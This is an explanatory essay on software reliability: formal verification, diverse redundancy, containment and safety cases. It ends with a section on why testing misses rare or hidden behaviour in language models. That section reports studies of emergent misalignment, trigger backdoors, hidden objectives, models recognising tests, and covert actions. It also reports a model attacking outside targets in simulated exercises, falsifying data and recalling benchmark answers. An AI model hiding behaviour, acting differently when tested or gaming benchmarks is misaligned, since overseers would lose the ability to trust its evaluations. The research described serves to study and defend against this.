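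These counts depend on how many people are searching and how good their tools are, as well as on how many faults are left, so they could rise for years even as the code improves. To detect a decline in the remaining faults, researchers would have to search successive versions of a program with the same model and the same budget, and record how many old faults each search found.

Carlini and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, though they varied the model and kept the code the same. They ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into programs from OSS-Fuzz, a project that fuzzes important open-source software. Two models of the previous generation each caused between 250 and 275 crashes in the two mildest classes, while Mythos Preview caused 595. The improved model thus found many problems that its predecessors had missed in the same programs. If one model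 starts to find fewer faults in a program, that is therefore poor evidence that few remain.

In The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation said that about 30 per cent of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. Many of the people searching for bugs probably ask the same few AI models similar questions, so they would tend to find the same faults first even if thousands of others remained. If they had worked independently, so much overlap would suggest that they had already found a sizeable share of the faults within their reach.

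Maintainers now receive reports faster than they can act on them. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, and to its knowledge the maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight. Some of the products Forescout examined no longer have a manufacturer to repair them. Rushing repairs is also risky. At Qi and colleagues' minimum rate of 3 per cent, 2,000 security repairs to one version of Linux would include about 60 bad ones.

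## What proof, diversity and containment add to testing

Bloch's binary search failed only on arrays larger than anyone had tried. A proof of the corrected line, `mid = low + (high - low) / 2`, covers arrays of every size. If 0 ≤ `low` ≤ `high` ≤ 2,147,483,647, then `high - low` is in the same range, so the subtraction cannot wrap round. Half the difference, rounded down, is no larger than the difference itself, so adding it to `low` gives a position between `low` and `high`. Testing all of the about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of values would take a computer 73 years at a billion pairs a second.

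This argument starts from a condition that holds before an instruction runs and derives one that holds afterwards. Programmers call the two conditions and the instruction a Hoare triple, after the Hoare who asked how software got so reliable without proof. They prove a longer program correct by showing that each instruction leaves the next one with the condition it needs. Bentley's proof of binary search failed because he treated computer integers as mathematical ones. In a *machine-checked* proof, a computer checks every step against a formal definition of the programming language. If that definition described 32-bit integers correctly, a proof that relied on Bentley's assumption would not pass.

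### The seL4 kernel

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a machine-checked proof of an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the computer. This one has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

The team started with an abstract specification of what the kernel must do in response to each request. A second, more detailed specification describes the data structures and algorithms, and the C program implements them. The team proved that the C program always behaves as the abstract specification allows, so if the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

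About 80 per cent of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concern *invariants*, conditions that the kernel must preserve throughout. Suppose the kernel keeps a list of programs waiting to run, and each entry points to the entries before and after it. To prove that these links always match, the team has to consider every instruction in the kernel that changes a pointer, even one that has nothing to do with the list. The proof can therefore rule out unexpected interactions that testers miss. The team also reduced the number of interactions by designing the kernel to run on a single processor, mostly with interrupts disabled, and by keeping device drivers outside it. They left kernels for several processors to later work, because proofs about simultaneous operations are much harder.

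NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre behind the project, reported in slides that 16 faults were found in testing and 460 during verification. Verification found 160 faults in the C code and about 150 each in the design and the specification. Debugging and testing took two months, while verifying the kernel took 12 person-years, plus ten to develop the methods. Testing therefore found about eight faults a month, and verification about three per person-month. But testing would have found faults more slowly as the frequent ones were removed, and it could not have shown when none remained. NICTA estimated that repeating a similar verification would take six person-years, compared with four to six for building a kernel by traditional engineering.

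### Where the proof stops

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where faults could remain. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It assumes that the hardware works and that the kernel manages the processor's memory caches correctly. Some devices can write directly to memory and could overwrite the kernel, so engineers have to verify their drivers as well. A separate proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in its model, and a program might still learn something from how long another program takes to run. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiled kernel against the C code.

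seL4's developers argue that such a list is an advantage, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small items instead of reading thousands of lines. That is a good argument as long as the list is complete. For one part of the proof, which concerns how the kernel itself uses memory, the developers admit that the computer cannot check whether they have included every necessary condition.

Tests of other verified programs have found faults mainly outside the proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 new faults in three years. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Yang's team found faults in its unverified parts but, after about six years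 of processor time, none in its verified optimisation stages. Every other compiler they tested had faults in its own optimisation stages. Since they tested all the compilers the same way, this is strong evidence that the proof made a difference.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in which several computers work together. They found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The faults came from false assumptions, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

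Engineers can use AI models to help write proofs without having to trust the models, because a small, well-understood program can check the proofs. If proofs took less work to write, engineers could verify more code, but people who understand what the system is for would still need to work out the specifications and assumptions.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers protect a system against broken hardware by giving it spare parts. In *N-version programming*, they try to protect it against design faults in the same way. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, independently of one another, a majority will fail on about three inputs in a million.

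The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities wrote programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million tests and compared the programs' answers with those of another program, which had already been run on several million tests.

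Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than one test in 100. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle between two of the points, seen from the third, is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. They did not blame the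 specification, which programmers had used and corrected in an earlier experiment.

Even if programmers never make exactly the same mistake, hard inputs can make their programs fail together. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 10 per cent of hard inputs and never on easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Multiplying these overall failure rates would suggest that two versions fail together on one input in a million. But they actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. This is because the first version fails only on hard inputs, where the second has a 10 per cent chance of failing too.

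Two versions are still ten times better than one in this example. Burns and Littlewood note in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that groups of three programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment were, on average, considerably more reliable than single ones. But it is hard to know how much a particular system has gained. To find out how often its versions fail together, engineers would have to test the whole system for as long as they would test a single program. For this reason, Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the level of reliability that aircraft need.

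Knight and Leveson's programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had less than a year's experience outside their courses. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on the method in life-critical systems until there was more evidence, but they did not conclude that it was useless.

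N-version programming used to be expensive, because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with producing many of them. But versions from the same model, or from models with similar training, probably share more mistakes than the 27 students' versions did. Engineers would have to measure how often such versions fail together before relying on them for extra reliability.

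### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, identified a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities. They considered systems like the one at Sizewell B, where either a program or a simpler hard-wired system can shut down the reactor. The program has about 100,000 lines, too many for a believable claim that it is free of faults, but the hard-wired system may be simple enough for one.

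Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *pA* be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *pB* the probability that B is imperfect, which means that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The system can fail only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives:

```
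chance that the system fails on a demand ≤ pA × pB
```

The multiplication is valid because whether B is free of faults does not depend on which demand arrives. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, and another complex program would be more likely to fail on it too. But a hard demand does not change the probability that B has a fault.

In practice, an assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and doubts about one may make her doubt the other. If A fails in testing, she may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, in which case B may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that a shared cause, such as a mistaken requirement or a faulty sensor, makes both channels fail.

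Suppose testing shows that A fails on at most one demand in 1,000, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that B is perfect, and she sets *C* at one in 100,000. The limit for the whole system is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. By the rule of three, engineers would need 150,000 demands without a failure to support that figure by testing the whole system, but only 3,000 to support the figure for A.

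Improving the backup does not lower the limit for the system proportionally. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives a similar example in which the assessor is 99.9 per cent sure that B is perfect. This tenfold improvement in *pB* lowers the limit only from 0.00002 to 0.000011. No improvement to either channel can take the limit below *C*.

The figure for A also depends on tests that match real demands and on a sound oracle. The figure for B is a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for *pB*, but they admit nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. If B fails once in its final tests, the claim of perfection is false, and they would replace the whole channel.

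Burns and Littlewood apply the same idea to programs that must finish by a deadline. Engineers estimate channel A's longest running time by timing many runs. For channel B, which performs only the essential calculations, they calculate an upper limit from a model of the code and the processor. The measurements may miss the slowest case, and the model may contain a wrong figure from the processor's manual, but neither mistake makes the other more likely. If the deadline itself is too late for safe flight, both channels could meet it and the aircraft could still become unstable.

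### Limiting the harm

Engineers can also assume that a program will fail and try to keep the failure from doing serious damage. An *interlock* blocks a dangerous action unless some condition holds, as the separate circuit on the Therac-20 did when it kept the beam off. *Isolation* keeps a failure in one part from spreading to others. The National Research Council suggests software and hardware barriers that prevent anyone from remotely controlling the critical functions of a medical device on a hospital network. It also cites a Navy support engineer who blamed the USS Yorktown's propulsion failure on inadequate separation between programs, which let one failure spread.

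A *safe shutdown* puts the system in a harmless state when something goes wrong. Knight and Leveson report that two programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, and that the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnects the system that moves the flaps and slats on the wings, because the crew can land safely without it. Safe shutdown is less demanding than voting because the system does not have to work out which program is right. But the shutdown is not triggered if both programs make the same mistake, and it works only if the system has a safe state to move to. An aircraft that loses an essential function in flight cannot stop where it is, as a train can, so it needs something else to take over that function.

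Containment can justify a narrow claim about a program that has many faults. Jackson (2009) writes in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* that a dependable radiotherapy system may become unavailable but must never overdose a patient. If a separate device limits the dose, engineers can concentrate on showing that the device works, but this doesn't establish whether the rest of the program is correct.

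Safeguards can have faults of their own. Jackson gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed in the rain at Warsaw in 1993. To stop the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, an interlock allowed it only when the wheels were turning. The aircraft skidded on the wet runway without its wheels turning, so the interlock blocked reverse thrust and the aircraft ran off the end. The software met its specification, so proving that it did would not have revealed the problem. Jackson thinks the designers might have noticed the problem if they had written the requirement in terms of being on the ground.

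In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby report that two computers controlled the fuel pumps, with the one rated healthier in charge. Both had known faults, and the one in charge could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably chose this rule to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended letting the separate device trigger the warning at any time.

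Adding safeguards increases false alarms. If either of two channels can shut down a reactor, either can also shut it down for no reason. A channel that checks its sensors ten times a second makes about 315 million checks a year, and a shut-down may be necessary on hardly any of them. If it wrongly triggers a shut-down once in 100 million checks, the reactor will stop needlessly about three times a year. Designers who make a safeguard less sensitive to avoid this may also make it miss a real emergency.

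### Putting the evidence together

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a 2007 report, the National Research Council recommended a broader version, called a dependability case, for important software. Developers state which properties the system must have and what they assume about its surroundings, then show how the evidence, normally from both tests and analysis, supports those claims. If safety depends on what pilots or operators do, the case also needs evidence that they will act as required.

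Suppose the supermarket wants to show that its original car park program never overcharges anyone. The program's arithmetic guarantees this as long as the clock runs evenly, so the engineers install a clock that ignores summer time. They test the clock on the night of the change and keep records to show that the program at the barrier is the one they analysed. A reviewer can check this argument even though the program still undercharges drivers who stay for more than a day. The National Research Council suggests that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. Jackson adds that the case must list every assumption the developers have not justified, to make clear who is responsible for checking each one.

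The National Research Council gives less weight than Hoare did to evidence about how developers work. It considers the link between method and product too weak to establish that a particular system is dependable, because even an organisation with the best methods can produce seriously flawed software. Good methods help explain why software is fairly reliable on average, but a safety case has to justify trust in a particular system.

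Several kinds of evidence can look stronger together than they are if they share a weakness. Suppose a supermarket's engineers test its parking-charge program on every pair of arrival and departure times, prove that it meets its specification, and compare it with a second program written by another team. If each check independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, the chance that all three miss it is 1 in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same description of the prices, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the description leaves out stays of more than a day, the chance that they all miss the fault is at least 5 per cent, which is 50 times as high. More tests, a longer proof or a third program based on the same description would not reduce the chance below 5 per cent.

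Assessors can allow for shared weaknesses by limiting the reliability they credit to any system, however good the evidence looks. According to Littlewood and Rushby, assessors in Britain commonly reject claims of a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

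## Why rare and hidden behaviour in AI models escapes testing

A reviewer can check that the car park program never overcharges because it has only three lines and the supermarket has a price list. Reviewers have nothing comparable to read for a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The code that runs the model is fairly short, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers called *weights*. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs come closer to a set of examples or earn higher scores. Nobody writes the rule that produces a particular answer, and the same weights contribute to answers about cookery, law and programming.

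When an AI model gives a dangerous answer, its developer cannot trace the failure to one misplaced instruction, as engineers could with the AT&T collapse, and has no complete specification to compare the answer with. OpenAI sets out principles for its models' behaviour in its Model Spec. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI teaches these principles through many varied examples, aiming for judgement that carries over to new situations. Where the principles do not settle a case, people may disagree about whether the model has failed.

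Models also usually lack the quality Halpern valued most in software, which is always giving the same response to the same input. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the computer normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question may therefore get a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time, so a tester who asks it once learns very little about how the model responds even to that question.

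### Repair by retraining

A programmer can repair the car park program by changing how it stores times, then check every line that uses them. A model's developer usually repairs a fault by *fine-tuning*, training the model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes weights that other behaviour also depends on.

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for example recommending that AI enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when users in the training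 examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so insecure code alone did not cause it.

A test that checks only whether a model obeys harmful requests could miss emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse. It also cites experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations had a similar effect on three families of models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage is broad but varies from question to question. Good answers to some questions are therefore weak evidence that a model will answer others well.

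*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse the damage, even if the data has nothing to do with the misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but it is also another case in which training on one subject changes behaviour on others.

These researchers chose bad examples on purpose, so their experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not how often an ordinary repair goes wrong, which Yin and colleagues measured for software patches. A milder example from normal development is OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed tasks from its own programmers with both models and used a monitoring system to flag misbehaviour. Lower-severity flags fell from 19.46 per cent of tasks with Sol to 13.62 per cent with Astra, but flags for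 searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent. Developers therefore have to repeat old tests after each round of training, including tests of behaviour they did not mean to change.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. By the rule of three, a model that gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries could still give nearly three million harmful answers to a billion queries.

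Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each query by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a safe answer on the first attempt, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in a trillion. Testers can treat the riskier query as a warning, especially if the highest elicitation probability they have found keeps rising as they add queries.

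The researchers found that this rise often follows a regular pattern, where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the test:

```
-log(highest probability among n queries) ≈ C / n^k
```

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The power of ten has gone from −6 to −4, so its size has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the forecast is:

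| Queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten riskiest queries in the test. They justify its shape with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

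In their main experiment, the researchers took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 questions about each, designed to extract instructions for making it. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these questions to forecast the highest probability of success among as many as 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method based on the whole range of questions did so 72 per cent of the time.

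These experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers repeatedly sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were right 75 per cent of the time.

They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set the model up for a job, such as sales or medical advice. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, less than half the error of the simpler method. But developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have made the model favour the bad option, and in those cases the error was 0.14, not much better than the simpler method's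 0.18.

A deployment can be dangerous even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data and forecast the combined risk for up to 500,000 queries.

The extrapolation fails if real queries differ from the test queries. Users may use a model for new kinds of work, and attackers adjust their questions when they see what the model refuses. The ten riskiest queries in a small test may also be unrepresentative by chance, or the test may be too small for the pattern to appear. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, but they checked forecasts across at most three powers of ten, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion means six. As with Butler and Finelli's extrapolation across eleven powers of ten,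 nobody can check such a forecast before relying on it.

Estimating a very small elicitation probability can take many samples. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have only a 5 per cent chance of producing one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a shortcut called *importance sampling*. The researchers alter the model to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10 in the altered model and one in 10,000 in the original. About 50 of 500 samples will be harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of an answer. Dividing their total weight of 0.05 by 500 gives the original model's probability of one in 10,000.

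The method produced estimates of about this size from 500 samples. It works for one query at a time, so testers still have to find the dangerous queries. It can also produce an estimate that is too low if the original model gives some kind of harmful answer that the altered version rarely gives.

### Triggers that no test contains

Some behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. If one query in a billion contains the trigger, a test with a million random queries has a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Jones and colleagues' method may not help, because it extrapolates from queries with a raised probability of producing the behaviour, and there may be no such queries without the trigger. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, a model gave misaligned answers when a trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise. Ordinary retraining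 may not remove such behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that under certain conditions testers cannot, in practice, find a trigger even by examining the model itself. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject". The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, and get the decision it wants. The bank's random checks will not reveal this *backdoor*, because the altered applications practically never occur by chance.

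Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The bank then has no practical way to find even one application that the backdoored classifier treats differently from the original. The company can still hide a backdoor if the bank can also inspect the weights and training data, but they proved this only for some simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer.

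Both results assume that the trainer is dishonest, that the bank has limited computing power, and that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. A single altered application would be enough to expose the backdoor, so a sufficient test exists, as in Howden's theorem, but the bank cannot find it without the key.

No test or inspection can therefore guarantee that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. The theorem does not show that such backdoors are common, or that anyone has put one in a commercial language model. It also does not apply to accidental faults, which nobody has hidden with cryptography, and the proof about full inspection does not cover the large networks used in language models.

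Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that even if a training method produced classifiers that perfectly resisted small changes to their inputs, a dishonest trainer could produce one that looked the same but could be made to misclassify any input by changing it slightly. An inspector with limited computing power could not certify the honest classifier without also risking certifying the dishonest one.

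They also discuss ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the company followed a standard procedure. This would cost much more than ordinary training, and it does not suit a bank that is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers. The bank could train the classifier a little more, but some backdoors would survive. It could also add random noise to each application to drown out small alterations, provided it knows how large the alterations can be. The National Research Council preferred evidence about a finished product to evidence about how its developers worked, but evidence about the training may be the only way to establish whether a classifier has a deliberately hidden backdoor.

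### Auditing models for hidden objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used for its own training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model text and read its replies. This fits the idea that access matters, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

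In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such audits repeatable by using another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator instead of human teams. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained away most of the models' tendency to disclose their behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator audited each model in 16 separate runs with each set of tools. In each run, it questioned the model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

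The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The average success rate was lowest, at 22.2 per cent, for models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and then received the stricter of two kinds of training against confession.

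In one of the hidden behaviours, the model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

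These success rates could be too high or too low for a real audit. The investigator knew that each model had something to hide and could make ten guesses, whereas a real auditor may have nothing to find and has no list of behaviours to check against. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges during ordinary training. But a more capable investigator might have succeeded more often.

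### When a model can recognise a test

The attendant's 3,000 correct fees were good evidence partly because the car park program charged the same whether or not anyone was checking. A language model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and may behave differently as a result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models, when asked, could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance.

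Suppose a model recognises every test and never misbehaves during one, but misbehaves on one real task in 100. A million tests will show no failures, and by the rule of three the developer will conclude that the model fails on fewer than three tasks per million. The true rate on real tasks is 10,000 per million, and running more tests would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

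If the model recognises a random half of the tests and behaves well in those, the measured failure rate is half the true one, which a developer could correct for. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because the most tempting scenes are often the most contrived. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test tasks give the model a chance to do serious harm, and it recognises 960 tests, including those 100. It recognises fewer than 10 per cent of the tests, yet the results provide no evidence about whether it would do serious harm when it doesn't recognise a test. Leaving out the 960 recognised tests does not help, because none of the remaining tests gives the model a chance to do serious harm.

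In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found evidence that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. When the researchers edited the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, adding remarks about being tested made covert actions less common, and removing such remarks made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests, although the experiment does not establish how much.

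Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra and found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest, according to OpenAI's system card. The older GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7 per cent of samples at the high setting. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

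OpenAI tried to make its test more realistic by replaying 54,218 real tasks from its programmers, with another model simulating the software tools that Astra called. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these replays, compared with 0.76 per cent for the models that had originally done the work. Because several models had done that work, OpenAI gives more weight to a direct comparison, in which it had another model pick the real version of each task from the original and the replay. That model picked Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time, fairly close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

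Serious misbehaviour in the replays was about 53 per cent less common with Astra than with Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the difference was about 57 per cent, so remarks about testing probably do not explain Astra's better result. But this check misses any test that a model recognises without saying so. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Claude Opus, version 4.5 remarked unprompted that it was being tested in 11.0 per cent of tests, and version 4.6 did so in only 2.3 per cent. Yet when the testers asked afterwards, version 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of the tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for version 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which quotes these figures, also cites evidence that knowledge about tests can make a model behave more safely even if it never mentions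 them.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The AISI put Astra in simulated security exercises where it seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by contributing malicious code to software that other people used. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, these results overstate the danger. The AISI could not yet say whether it does, and models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

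### Tests with faulty answers

Even a model that behaves the same in tests and in real use can get the wrong score if the oracle is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard test of programming ability, contains 500 problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. Expert software engineers had reviewed every problem before OpenAI released it in 2024.

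OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). Some tests required details that a correct repair did not need. In one case, a solution failed unless it used the function name `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. Other tests required repairs to faults that the description left out.

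If no model could fairly pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so small differences between leading models' scores could no longer reveal much about their programming ability.

Models could also pass unfairly, because the problems and their solutions were on the internet and had ended up in training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these could be passed only by using a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not require, and the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks.

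OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to developers, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI investigators under human supervision rejected 200 tasks, and human engineers rejected 249. Many of the faults were the same as in the earlier benchmark, but some tests were too lenient and passed incomplete repairs. Engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, more than twice the share the AI investigators found.

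The leading score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If about 512 of the 731 tasks are sound, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least 75 broken ones. It may have guessed what a strict test required, passed a lenient test with an incomplete fix, or reproduced an answer it had already seen. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped the test because some models copied fixes from the projects' version histories.

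These answers were relatively easy to check because a computer can run the repaired program. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks, a model had to classify each action by whether a reasonable user would both not expect it and strongly object to it. The classifying model can make mistakes too, and running a program cannot settle a disputed case.

### What testers can do with models

Testers also have some advantages with language models. They can copy a model exactly and start every copy from the same situation, so they can repeat a test 10,000 times without the model remembering earlier runs. A pilot whom an examiner put through the same emergency repeatedly would remember it.

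Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17 per cent. At that rate, a tester who did only 100 runs would have an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsified data. Apollo then added an explanation of the harm that false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 more runs. Few organisations could repeat an experiment on human researchers 30,000 times, let alone in three days. Apollo's doubts about evaluation awareness still apply to these runs.

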